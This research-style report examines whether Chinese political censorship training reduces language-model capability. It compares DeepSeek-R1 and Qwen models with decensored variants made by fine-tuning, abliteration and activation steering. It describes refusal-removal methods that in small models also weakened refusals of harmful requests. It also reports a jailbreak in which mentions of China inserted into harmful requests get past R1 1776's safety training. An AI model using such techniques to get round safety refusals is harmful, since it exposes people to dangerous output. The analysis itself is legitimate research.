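# Does political conformity training make Chinese language models less capable?

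## What political conformity training is, and what it could cost a model

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large body of writing and is then trained further to answer questions, solve mathematics problems and write code. Chinese companies build several of the most widely used ones, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen family and Moonshot AI's Kimi. When a user asks these models about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or the status of Taiwan, they often refuse to answer, deflect, or restate the Chinese government's position as fact. Political conformity training is the training developers use to produce this behaviour, and researchers disagree about how it affects the rest of the model.

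Some people see no measurable cost. They usually cite R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer censored questions and that kept its scores on general tests. Others think the cost is limited to questions about China, where the model gets facts wrong or reasons badly. The broadest claim is that the training also harms performance on tasks with no political content. For example, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet.

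### What Chinese rules require

The legal duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". A single clause of that article bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image, as well as obscenity, the promotion of terrorism and false information. Article 14 bears most directly on training. It requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, report it, and correct the fault by measures such as "model optimization training". Article 17 also requires providers of services that can shape public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

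Article 2 of the Measures limits these duties to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A firm in Berlin that runs a downloaded Qwen model for German customers therefore has no duties under the Measures. But if Alibaba has published the same model that it prepared for the Chinese market, the firm still gets the effects of the training.

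"Core Socialist Values" is too vague a target to train a model on. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets numerical requirements. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main text requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. Eight of these risks restate Article 4 almost word for word. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in settings such as medical advice.

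The standard defines the output that counts toward the 90 percent as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A developer whose model falls short therefore has to change the model itself, because censoring its output before it reaches the user would not count.

An appendix, which the issuing agencies mark "for Reference", describes how to run the tests:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
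|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

On a sample of 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted bank has to include questions about China's system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses every question about China will fail. It has to learn to tell permitted questions from forbidden ones, and to give answers to the permitted ones that pass the first test.

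That helps explain why conformity involves much more than refusal. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models. They found none completely free of what the Communist Party calls information guidance, the careful selection of what readers get to see. Some of the Qwen models gave guided answers in English that they did not give in Chinese.

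It is uncertain how strictly regulators apply these requirements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures when competition is so fierce and companies release models so quickly. The drafters based the standard on technical documentation that their committee published in February 2024, so developers of models older than the standard, including R1, had that document as a guide.

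### Where control enters a system

A developer can shape a model's politics at four points. The earliest is the choice of text for pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Under the standard, developers should sample every source, discard any in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter what remains. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes excluding everything objectionable from data on this scale as effectively impossible. A pretrained model has therefore probably been trained on a fair amount of material that it will later have to avoid.

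The developer next fine-tunes the model on example answers. It shows the model a prompt and the desired answer, perhaps a polite refusal or the official formula on Taiwan, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make that answer more likely. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard lists both methods as ways to make a model safe. Political conformity training means these two stages, which are part of post-training, or all training after pretraining.

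Political training could impair a model's other abilities because both stages alter the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills. Lin (2026) makes this point in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, arguing against the common view that alignment is a detachable filter on a neutral core. The argument shows only that such harm is possible, not that it occurs.

The last point of control is outside the model, in filters that the company runs on its servers. Ablove and colleagues studied five Chinese services in March 2025: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They sent each one 80 sensitive queries in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeated the process five times, and intercepted the traffic between browser and server. Some services blocked the question before it reached the model. Others interfered at the web search stage, or cut off the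 answer while the model was writing it. In some of these cutoffs, the service withdrew a nearly complete answer that had already reached the user's computer.

A filter of this kind cannot damage the model's weights, so removing it leaves the model as capable as it was before the filter was added. Tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are therefore better evidence than tests through a company's app. On a researcher's own machine the company's filter is absent, so a refusal or a mistake must come from the model. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1 as having some of its censorship in the weights and some in the filters around the official app. Testing only the app makes it hard to tell which of these caused a refusal or a mistake.

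### Capability, willingness and sales

Capability is what a model can do, as distinct from willingness, which is what it will do when asked. A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen may know a lot about it, and a different wording or a little retraining may bring that knowledge out. The user gets no answer either way, but the distinction is decisive in judging whether the training damaged the model. A refusal withholds one answer, whereas a loss of capability would make the model worse at tasks such as algebra or finding bugs.

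When political training teaches a model to state a false official account as fact, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model has lost the correct account or has only learned to withhold it. Much of the dispute over capability losses confined to topics about China concerns such cases.

Censorship may also have a commercial cost. The news agency IANS, in *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), summarised an August article in East Asia Forum that called censorship a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions, citing government bans and a fall in estimated DeepSeek app downloads from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) had taken the opposite view in March, and the figures for developers fit that view better. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission,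 Luong (2026) put the number of Qwen-derived models on the sharing site Hugging Face at more than 100,000. None of these figures measures capability, because a government can ban an excellent model and a developer can choose a mediocre one for its price.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term alignment tax for performance that a model loses because someone trained it to behave in a desired way. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a definition for safety training that carries over to political training without alteration. Let θ₀ stand for all the weights of the model before the training and θ for the weights afterwards. Take a collection of harmless reasoning problems, let the model answer them, and mark each answer. The average mark is the model's reasoning score:

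J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here x is a problem, y is the model's answer, R is the mark, and E means the average over problems and answers. The effect of the training is the difference

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and the tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative. If the score holds steady or rises, the tax is zero.

Suppose a model solves 470 of 500 mathematics problems before political training and 455 afterwards. Then J(θ₀) = 0.94, J(θ) = 0.91 and Δ = −0.03, a tax of three percentage points. If it had solved 475 afterwards, Δ would be +0.01 and there would be no tax.

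The problems in this definition are harmless ones in mathematics, code and logic. A model has no political reason to refuse an algebra question, so its willingness to answer has little effect on J(θ). If the problems were about Chinese history, refusals would lower J(θ) even if the model had forgotten nothing.

Sun and colleagues also show where such a tax would come from. Training proceeds in small steps, and each goal pulls the weights in its own direction, which mathematicians call a gradient. Write g_s for the gradient of the safety goal, g_r for that of the reasoning goal and η for the size of the step. Compared with a step of reasoning training alone, adding the safety goal lowers the reasoning score by approximately

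−η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. In a toy model with two weights, where g_r = (1, 0), g_s = (−0.2, 1) and η = 0.1, the inner product is −0.2 and the step lowers the reasoning score by 0.02. If the −0.2 is changed to 0, the step leaves the reasoning score unchanged, to this order of approximation, but still moves the second weight just as far towards the safety goal.

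They study training against harmful requests, but the algebra is the same whatever the training is for. Political training will make a model somewhat worse at mathematics if the two goals change its weights in conflicting directions, but will have very little effect if the directions are close to perpendicular. The theory does not determine which is true of a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so someone has to measure it.

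### Four ways to look for a cost

The formula requires two versions of the same model, one from just before its political training and one from just after. Outsiders seldom have both. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released finished models and, in some cases, the raw pretrained versions, but all of post-training separates the two, including the training that taught the model to follow instructions and reason at length. Researchers have therefore had to use substitutes.

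The best-known substitute compares an original model with a decensored variant, a copy that others have retrained or edited so that it answers the questions the original avoids. If political training had lowered the original's mathematics score, removing its effects might raise the score again. The method depends on how much of that training's effect the changes remove. DeepSeek variants that developers had "abliterated", or edited to remove the tendency to refuse, still gave guided answers when China Media Project researchers tested them. Where that happens, equal scores show only that a conforming model did as well as a somewhat less conforming one.

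A team can also train a model to comply more closely and test it before and after. Because θ₀ is known, this design comes closest to the definition. Its weakness is that the team's training method may be gentler or cruder than a Chinese developer's.

Another design changes the prompt instead of the weights. The researcher gives one model the same task twice, once in neutral wording and once with a trigger phrase, a politically sensitive term that has no bearing on the task. A difference in quality between the two answers is evidence of spillover. Ordinary benchmarks would miss this effect because their questions hardly ever contain such terms. One reason to look for it is that, in Lin's account of R1, a prompt that mixes subjects can make the model abandon its step-by-step reasoning once a sensitive sub-question appears. But this design would not detect a loss of quality that affected every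 answer equally, because the two answers would not differ.

Finally, researchers can compare Chinese models with foreign ones. This can be informative about answers on Chinese politics, where the models behave very differently, but it is nearly useless for judging whether political training reduces general ability. The models also differ in size, data, training method and hardware, and Chinese developers have worked under American restrictions on advanced chips since 2022. The effects of these differences could hide a loss of ability from political training or be mistaken for one.

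### What the tests measure

Most of the evidence takes the form of scores on a handful of public benchmarks:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web.
- MATH-500: 500 competition mathematics problems from a larger collection called MATH.
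- AIME: an American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, with 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- MGSM: primary-school word problems in arithmetic, in several languages.
- LiveCodeBench: programming problems from recent coding contests, which the organisers keep adding to so that models are less likely to have seen them in training.
- Chinese SimpleQA: short factual questions in Chinese, each with a single correct answer.

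Chinese SimpleQA scores are harder to interpret than the others. Some of the questions come close to subjects that Chinese models have learned to avoid, and a refusal earns no credit. A low score can therefore result from missing knowledge or from refusals to give answers the model could have produced.

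## The case for no measurable cost: DeepSeek-R1 with its censorship removed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that avoided most sensitive questions about Chinese politics. In the company's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics. This is weak evidence that political training did no harm, because R1 might have done better without it. One way to check is to compare R1 with versions that have had the censorship removed.

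Perplexity made a decensored copy of R1 in February 2025, and Microsoft made another in April using different data. Both companies removed nearly all the censorship they could measure. Perplexity's copy censored no sensitive prompts, down from about 85 percent in the original. Scores on English tests of mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most two points. If the censorship had been making R1 less capable, removing it should have produced some improvement.

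R1's development gives the view a little more support. DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without any example answers. R1-Zero scored 71.0 percent on AIME 2024, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), while the finished R1 scored 79.8 percent. R1 went through more post-training, presumably including most of the political training. Any harm from the political training was therefore smaller than the benefit of the rest, though there may still have been some.

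### How Perplexity made R1 1776

eWeek quoted Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, as saying it retrained R1 because it could not use the model's reasoning until it had dealt with the bias and censorship.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. The team then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise those topics in several languages, and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts that very probably touched on at least one topic. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the prompts came from users and that Perplexity discarded any that contained personal information.

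For each prompt, the team then produced a factual answer with a reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, in R1's usual style. The traces probably helped protect R1's other abilities by keeping the new training close to what the model already did. Training on thousands of answers without traces might have taught it to stop working through problems. Perplexity described finding accurate, well-reasoned answers as one of the hardest parts of the job, and The Decoder noted that the company did not disclose where they came from. If a stronger model wrote the traces, R1 1776 could have picked up some reasoning skill along with the facts, which would complicate the comparison with R1.

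In the last step, Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on the pairs of prompts and replies. It then tested the new model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 sensitive prompts in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged whether each reply was evasive or sanitised. R1 had censored around 85 percent of such prompts, but the judges rated every reply from R1 1776 as uncensored. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model censored roughly 73 percent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o none.

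### The scores Perplexity reported

Perplexity compared the two models on MMLU, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and DROP, a reading test whose questions often require arithmetic on the facts in a passage. It also used internal tests that it did not specify. Except on AIME, the scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. Perplexity concludes in its model card, *R1 1776*, that decensoring the model had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

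The AIME figures contain a puzzle. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives 79.8 percent for the variant and 80.96 percent for the original. But 79.8 is the score DeepSeek published for the original, so the summary may have the two the wrong way round. Perplexity's practice elsewhere makes that more likely. When it compared a smaller pair of models, it took the original's scores from DeepSeek's paper wherever the paper reported them and ran only the missing tests itself. If it did the same here, the original's score is 79.8 and the variant gained 1.16 points. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument. AIME 2024 consists of two papers with 30 problems between them, so 1.16 points is about a third of one problem. (Fractions of a problem arise because testers average over several attempts.)

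The smaller pair gives the more detailed comparison. DeepSeek had also trained Meta's Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, on answers that R1 wrote. This technique, called distillation, passes some of a large model's ability to a smaller one. It evidently passed on the censorship too. Perplexity released its own distilled version, and Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* sets the two side by side:

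| Test | DeepSeek's distilled model | Perplexity's distilled model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China censorship | 80.53 | 0.2 | −80.33 |
| Internal tests (average) | 47.64 | 48.4 | +0.76 |
| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.5 | 94.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU | 88.52 | 88.40 | −0.12 |
| DROP | 84.55 | 84.83 | +0.28 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.05 | −0.15 |

Scores on the five public tests changed by an average of 0.06 points, and the largest change, on MATH-500, amounts to one or two problems in 500. However, Perplexity ran the original model only on MMLU and DROP. For the other three tests, it compared its own results with DeepSeek's published ones, which makes those comparisons less reliable because two teams rarely test under identical conditions.

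### An outsider's test that first went the other way

Later that February, the Hugging Face user sszymczyk reported in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1* that R1 1776 was much worse than R1 at hard problems. The user had run both models on lineage-bench, a test that lists who is whose ancestor or descendant within a group, then asks how two of the people are related. The models did about equally well with groups of 8 or 16 people, but with 64, R1 scored 0.780 and R1 1776 scored 0.205.

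A Perplexity engineer suspected that the test had cut the answers short. sszymczyk replied with reasoning traces that began normally and then degenerated into stray capitals, missing spaces and mangled words. The engineer then found a fault in the software that Perplexity uses to run the model for customers. A copy of R1 1776 that the engineer had confirmed was working scored 0.775 with 64 people. After Perplexity repaired the service, sszymczyk repeated the benchmark using credits from the company, and R1 1776 ranked first. A further round with 128 people showed almost no difference between the models.

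This is some of the better evidence for parity. The tester had no stake in Perplexity's success and had first published a result that embarrassed the company. The problems also required long chains of reasoning, in which a slightly damaged model would probably make mistakes. In the same exchange, the engineer wrote that Perplexity had done no significant tuning for reasoning and had only tried to maintain the original's performance. So an unrelated improvement probably isn't masking a loss in R1 1776's scores, unless that improvement came from the undisclosed source of the traces.

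### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft used far more data for its variant, which *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) announced on 17 April. The team collected keywords on blocked topics, turned them into questions and translated the questions into various languages. R1 and some of Microsoft's internal models then wrote answers with reasoning traces, which produced about 350,000 examples. The team added 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training set, to teach the model to refuse harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests. The training removed refusals on blocked topics but added others. For instance, MAI-DS-R1 declines to reproduce the lyrics of "Piano Man", which R1 and R1 1776 both supply.

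R1 generated much of the material used to train MAI-DS-R1 to answer questions on blocked topics. This suggests that R1 had retained much of the relevant information even though its answers omitted it, which favours the view that censorship did not make the model less capable. The internal models also contributed, so the data cannot show how much R1 could have supplied by itself.

To test the decensored models, Microsoft assembled 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 gave an uncensored answer to 30.7 percent of them, R1 1776 to 99.1 percent and MAI-DS-R1 to 99.3 percent, so a rival company's test confirms that Perplexity had removed nearly all the refusals. The two decensored models differed more in how well their replies addressed the question. On a scale from 0 to 4, R1 1776 averaged 2.76 and MAI-DS-R1 3.62, compared with 1.68 for R1. Hassan and colleagues thought R1 1776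 lost marks for "templated responses" that were factual but sometimes beside the point.

R1's conformity can extend to questions that don't mention China. In one of their examples, R1 was asked for the pros and cons of population control and replied with a paragraph praising the Chinese government's population policies, without listing any cons. Both variants gave an ordinary list of arguments on each side.

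For general ability, Microsoft put all three models through the same set of tests. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's page on the company's Azure service, reports these results among others, in percent:

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| MATH | 83.3 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| MGSM, English | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| MGSM, Chinese | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.0 |
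| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.6 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 89.7 | 87.4 | 91.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, writing a whole program | 70.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, completing a partial program | 26.0 | 20.0 | 54.0 |

Each model tried the 30 AIME problems twice and got 44 of its 60 attempts right. The identical scores are a coincidence, made more likely by the small number of attempts.

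Microsoft also ran seven other tests, mostly of common sense and general knowledge. Across all 16 tests, MAI-DS-R1 beat R1 on ten, tied on two and did worse on four. Most of these differences were around a point. R1 1776 beat R1 on three, tied on two and did worse on eleven, including all four programming tests. Perplexity had based its claim of parity on public tests it chose, none of which covered programming.

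Censorship probably wasn't suppressing a large programming ability in R1, although MAI-DS-R1's jump from 26 to 54 percent on partial programs is the one result that suggests it was. R1 1776 had lost its censorship just as thoroughly, but its score on the same task fell to 20 percent. A real gain in programming skill should also have shown up in whole programs, where MAI-DS-R1 did slightly worse than R1. Microsoft capped LiveCodeBench answers at 8,000 tokens, and a model can fail by running out of tokens or by returning its code in the wrong format. MAI-DS-R1 may have learned to avoid one of those errors.

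### The fall in Chinese arithmetic

Microsoft singled out one result, a "significant regression" by R1 1776 on the Chinese version of MGSM. Of the 250 problems in that version, R1 solved 220, MAI-DS-R1 solved 225 and R1 1776 solved 199. On the same problems in English, the number solved differed by at most two among the three models.

Microsoft gave no cause. The February server fault is an unlikely explanation, because it affected long problems but not short ones, and these problems are short. Something in Perplexity's retraining more probably disrupted how the model works in Chinese. Perplexity's published results would not have revealed this, because MMLU, DROP, MATH-500 and AIME are all in English, but the company still claimed parity for the model as a whole.

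For a Chinese-speaking user, the decensored model is worse at arithmetic than the censored one. This drop isn't evidence that political training harms a model, because it appeared when Perplexity removed the effects of that training. Decensoring doesn't have to cause a drop either, since MAI-DS-R1 answers as many blocked questions as Perplexity's model and did slightly better than R1 in Chinese.

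This weakens the argument that political training does not reduce capability, but less directly. A variant's score differs from R1's by whatever the model gained from losing its political training, minus whatever it lost in the retraining. As long as the retraining seemed harmless, unchanged scores meant that there had been nothing to gain. But retraining is now known to have lowered a score by 8.4 points in one case. If removing the censorship had raised R1 1776's English mathematics score by one point and clumsy fine-tuning had lowered it by one, Perplexity would also have measured no change. MAI-DS-R1 is better evidence for this reason, though its 110,000 safety examples could also have lowered its scores.

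A large gain could have been cancelled only by an equally large loss in the same subject, and this would need to have happened in both variants, which two companies trained on different data. That is hard to believe. A gain of about a point could easily have gone unnoticed. Whether these tests could detect an effect that small is a separate statistical question.

### Scores from other testers

Perplexity and Microsoft each tested their own product and had a commercial reason to report no loss of capability. Beyond the lineage-bench results, independent scores for the variants are scarce. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an index of seven evaluations on all leading models, described in its *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), but it has tested R1 1776 far less fully than R1. Two other sites republish its figures. Design for Online's *R1 1776* gives the variant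 95.4 percent on MATH-500, and Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)* gives the original 96.6 percent, a difference of six problems in 500.

The same two sites list overall index scores of 12.0 for R1 1776 and 18.8 for R1, but this gap is not reliable evidence of a loss in capability. Design for Online warns that it has minimal benchmark data for R1 1776 beyond the index figure itself, so the two scores probably come from different tests.

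Even the original R1's scores vary by tester. On AIME, R1 scored 79.8 percent in DeepSeek's test, 73.3 in Microsoft's and 68.3 in Artificial Analysis's. These scores for the same unaltered model differ by more than 11 points, so a difference of one or two points between a variant tested by one laboratory and the original tested by another means very little. Comparisons in which one tester runs both models, as in Microsoft's table and lineage-bench, deserve more weight. Microsoft's work has also become harder to repeat. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* records that no provider on that service has offered MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025, so a researcher would have to run the 671-billion-parameter model privately.

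A third decensored R1 appeared in November 2025, from the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. The company's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) describes locating the weights that store the political restrictions and removing them, along with more than 300 billion other parameters that contributed little to performance. The team then retrained the model to restore its accuracy and reported "minimal accuracy loss" on six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems in English.

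If the political restrictions are stored in weights that a developer can remove separately, they are less likely to be entangled with reasoning. But this model is poor evidence about whether the restrictions reduce capability, because the company removed the censorship and nearly half the parameters at the same time, then trained what remained. Compression could have lowered the scores by a few points and removing the censorship could have recovered some of them, and the final scores would not separate the two effects.

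### Newer models

R1 is now an old model. DeepSeek's May 2025 update raised its score from 60 to 68 on the index Artificial Analysis used at the time, as large a gain as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* describes them as built for long agentic tasks and able to take an entire codebase in one prompt. No one appears to have published capability scores comparing either model with a decensored copy.

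The nearest work on V4 tested whether censorship carries over to a distilled model, not whether removing it reduces capability. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that the San Francisco company CTGT had distilled a smaller model from V4-Flash for this test. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and had models from four American laboratories judge the answers. V4-Flash claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

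DeepSeek's distilled Llama had the opposite result, scoring 80.53 on Perplexity's measure of censorship. CTGT did not establish why its own model did not inherit the censorship. A distilled model is a different, smaller model, so its scores cannot show what political training did to V4-Flash. Albergotti reports that CTGT's distilled models did well on tests of financial reasoning but remained far behind Moonshot's Kimi models, as one would expect from their size alone.

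No recent decensored DeepSeek model has published scores, but a decensored version of GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, does. Multiverse Computing released it in July 2026 together with a decensored Qwen model. The company's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) puts the GLM version within one to three points of the original on most tests. Its score rose from 25.60 to 30.16 on LiveCodeBench and fell from 42 to 38 on TerminalBench, where a model has to complete tasks through a computer's command line. Multiverse also tested its own product after a round of healing, which could account for the rise, the fall or both. TerminalBench is the closest of these tests to the agent work that people now give such models, and neither Perplexity nor Microsoft reported results from a similar test for R1.

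## Qwen models with political censorship removed

Perplexity and Microsoft decensored R1 by training it on new answers, so some of the altered models' strong results could have come from the new material. People working on Alibaba's Qwen models have also tried a method that supplies no new answers. They look for the internal activity that accompanies a political refusal and alter it directly. When a Qwen model altered this way begins to discuss Tiananmen, it must be drawing on what it had already learned.

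The edited Qwen models mostly kept their scores, as the R1 variants did. The one sizeable drop was nine points on engineering questions, and the edit itself is the most likely cause.

### Finding the refusal inside the model

Each layer of a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for political questions that the model refuses tend to lie apart from the points for questions it answers, and a line from one group to the other gives a direction. Steering shifts the activations along that direction while the model writes. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) controls the shift with a single number. Negative values weaken the censorship, positive values strengthen it, and zero only cancels the model's own signal along that direction.

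*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that intervening along directions unrelated to politics did not systematically reduce political refusals in any of 18 control conditions on five models.

Results like these support the view that conformity is shallow. If a small adjustment ends the refusals without affecting performance in mathematics and coding, political training probably taught the model to refuse without erasing its knowledge. The training may still have made the model less capable, because the ease of removing refusals doesn't show how much capability was lost when they were trained in.

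Steering stops the refusals but leaves in place the other changes that political training made to the weights. If that training had also made the model slightly worse at algebra, the steered copy would still have that weakness and would get the same score as the unsteered one. Retraining might restore a lost skill, but steering is very unlikely to.

Equal scores before and after an edit are therefore evidence against only one kind of capability loss, in which the refusal mechanism interferes with ordinary tasks while the model runs. They are much better evidence about whether the model still has the knowledge it withheld before the edit.

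### Steering an 80-billion-parameter model

The most detailed benchmark results come from Multiverse Computing, the Spanish company that also decensored R1 and GLM 5.1. Its paper *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) mainly studies Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. It tests the model on 340 prompts about sensitive Chinese politics and uses another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to judge the replies. The judge counted deflections and party-line answers as refusals because Qwen often avoids a question without openly refusing. For example, when asked about censorship, it might describe public discourse in China as vibrant.

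They then applied their best method to that model and to two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. The figures are percentages before and after steering:

| Measure | 80B Thinking | 4B Thinking | 4B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts refused | 92.35 → 23.82 | 81.47 → 34.71 | 89.12 → 32.65 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
| GSM8K | 96.66 → 96.13 | 95.00 → 95.07 | 93.40 → 93.63 |
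| HumanEval | 95.73 → 93.90 | 87.20 → 86.59 | 73.78 → 73.17 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 88.54 → 88.54 | 85.77 → 87.99 | 83.92 → 83.36 |
| MMLU-Pro, engineering | 76.88 → 67.70 | 66.77 → 66.15 | 61.61 → 61.20 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 75.06 → 75.31 | 67.11 → 67.48 | 67.24 → 66.14 |
| MMLU-Pro, philosophy | 72.95 → 69.54 | 55.31 → 57.11 | 58.72 → 59.32 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The remaining political refusals are partly intentional. García-Ferrero and colleagues aimed for a refusal rate of 30 to 40 percent, since some of the prompts could incite insurrection or involve acts with severe legal penalties.

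The steered model got 89 fewer of the 969 engineering questions right, a drop too large to put down to chance. The team tried eight combinations of method and data on the 80B model, and all eight lowered the engineering score, by 2 to 9 points. They tested only three of MMLU-Pro's subjects, to save computing time, so similar losses could exist in the others.

One of the eight combinations helps explain the fall. It used the strongest push but still left the model refusing 67 percent of political prompts. The model lost 6 points on engineering and nearly 6 on GSM8K, where the other versions lost at most 2.4. This version removed the least censorship, so it should have lost the least if removing censorship caused the losses. It is more likely that a hard push disturbs activations the model also needs for working through problems.

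So the engineering loss is evidence that this edit was somewhat crude, or that the direction overlaps with something the model uses to answer engineering questions. It isn't evidence that Alibaba's political training had harmed the model's engineering, because if an edit could undo such harm, the model would do better on those questions afterward. As with R1 1776, though, the edit could have produced a small gain that a larger loss outweighed.

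The 4B models lost almost nothing on the capability tests, but they became much more likely to answer harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, so an edit aimed at political refusals weakens the others too. Even in the 80B model, political refusals could be only partly separated from other refusals. When the team edited the model to refuse more political questions instead, its refusal rate on questions about world politics rose from 25 percent to as much as 72 percent, with a modest increase in other refusals. An edit strong enough to block every political question also made the model refuse most ordinary prompts.

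García-Ferrero and colleagues cite earlier work that traced refusals in general to a single direction. They think the truth is more complicated, because the ten largest components of their steering vector make up only 1.9 percent of its total magnitude. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because a single direction can involve thousands of a model's internal dimensions, just as north-east combines north and east. The figure does mean that nobody could remove the censorship by deleting a handful of numbers.

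### The version Multiverse released

On 23 December 2025 the company published an edited copy of the 80B model that anyone can download. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, the model card, puts refusals on the same set of political prompts at 25.96 percent, down from 92.65. On a second set, made up of prompts that Qwen models are known to refuse, they fell from 69.47 percent to 1.05. The card gives nine capability scores, here in percent:

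| Test | Original | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 97.2 | +0.5 |
| HumanEval | 94.5 | 93.9 | −0.6 |
| IFEval | 89.8 | 89.1 | −0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 86.8 | +1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.5 | 79.6 | +2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9 | 83.3 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro in Spanish | 78.1 | 78.4 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro in Hindi | 71.9 | 72.3 | +0.4 |

These results are as close to parity as any published for R1, and the edit added no training data. The largest change, on GPQA Diamond, was about four questions out of 198. Such scores can also vary between reports of the same model. On HumanEval, the unaltered model solved 157 of 164 problems in the research paper and 155 on the model card, while the edited versions solved 154 in both.

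The card doesn't break MMLU-Pro down by subject, so it's unclear whether the engineering loss is still there. Engineering makes up about 8 percent of the test, so a nine-point fall in it would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points. The one clear loss among the R1 variants was in R1 1776's arithmetic in Chinese, but Multiverse tested Spanish and Hindi instead of Chinese.

Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) claims "identical behavior on non-censored prompts", which overstates the company's own results. Multiverse inserted mentions of China into a set of harmful requests, a technique that the company says gets past R1 1776's safety training. The original Qwen refused 97.07 percent of these requests, and the edited copy refused 88.48 percent.

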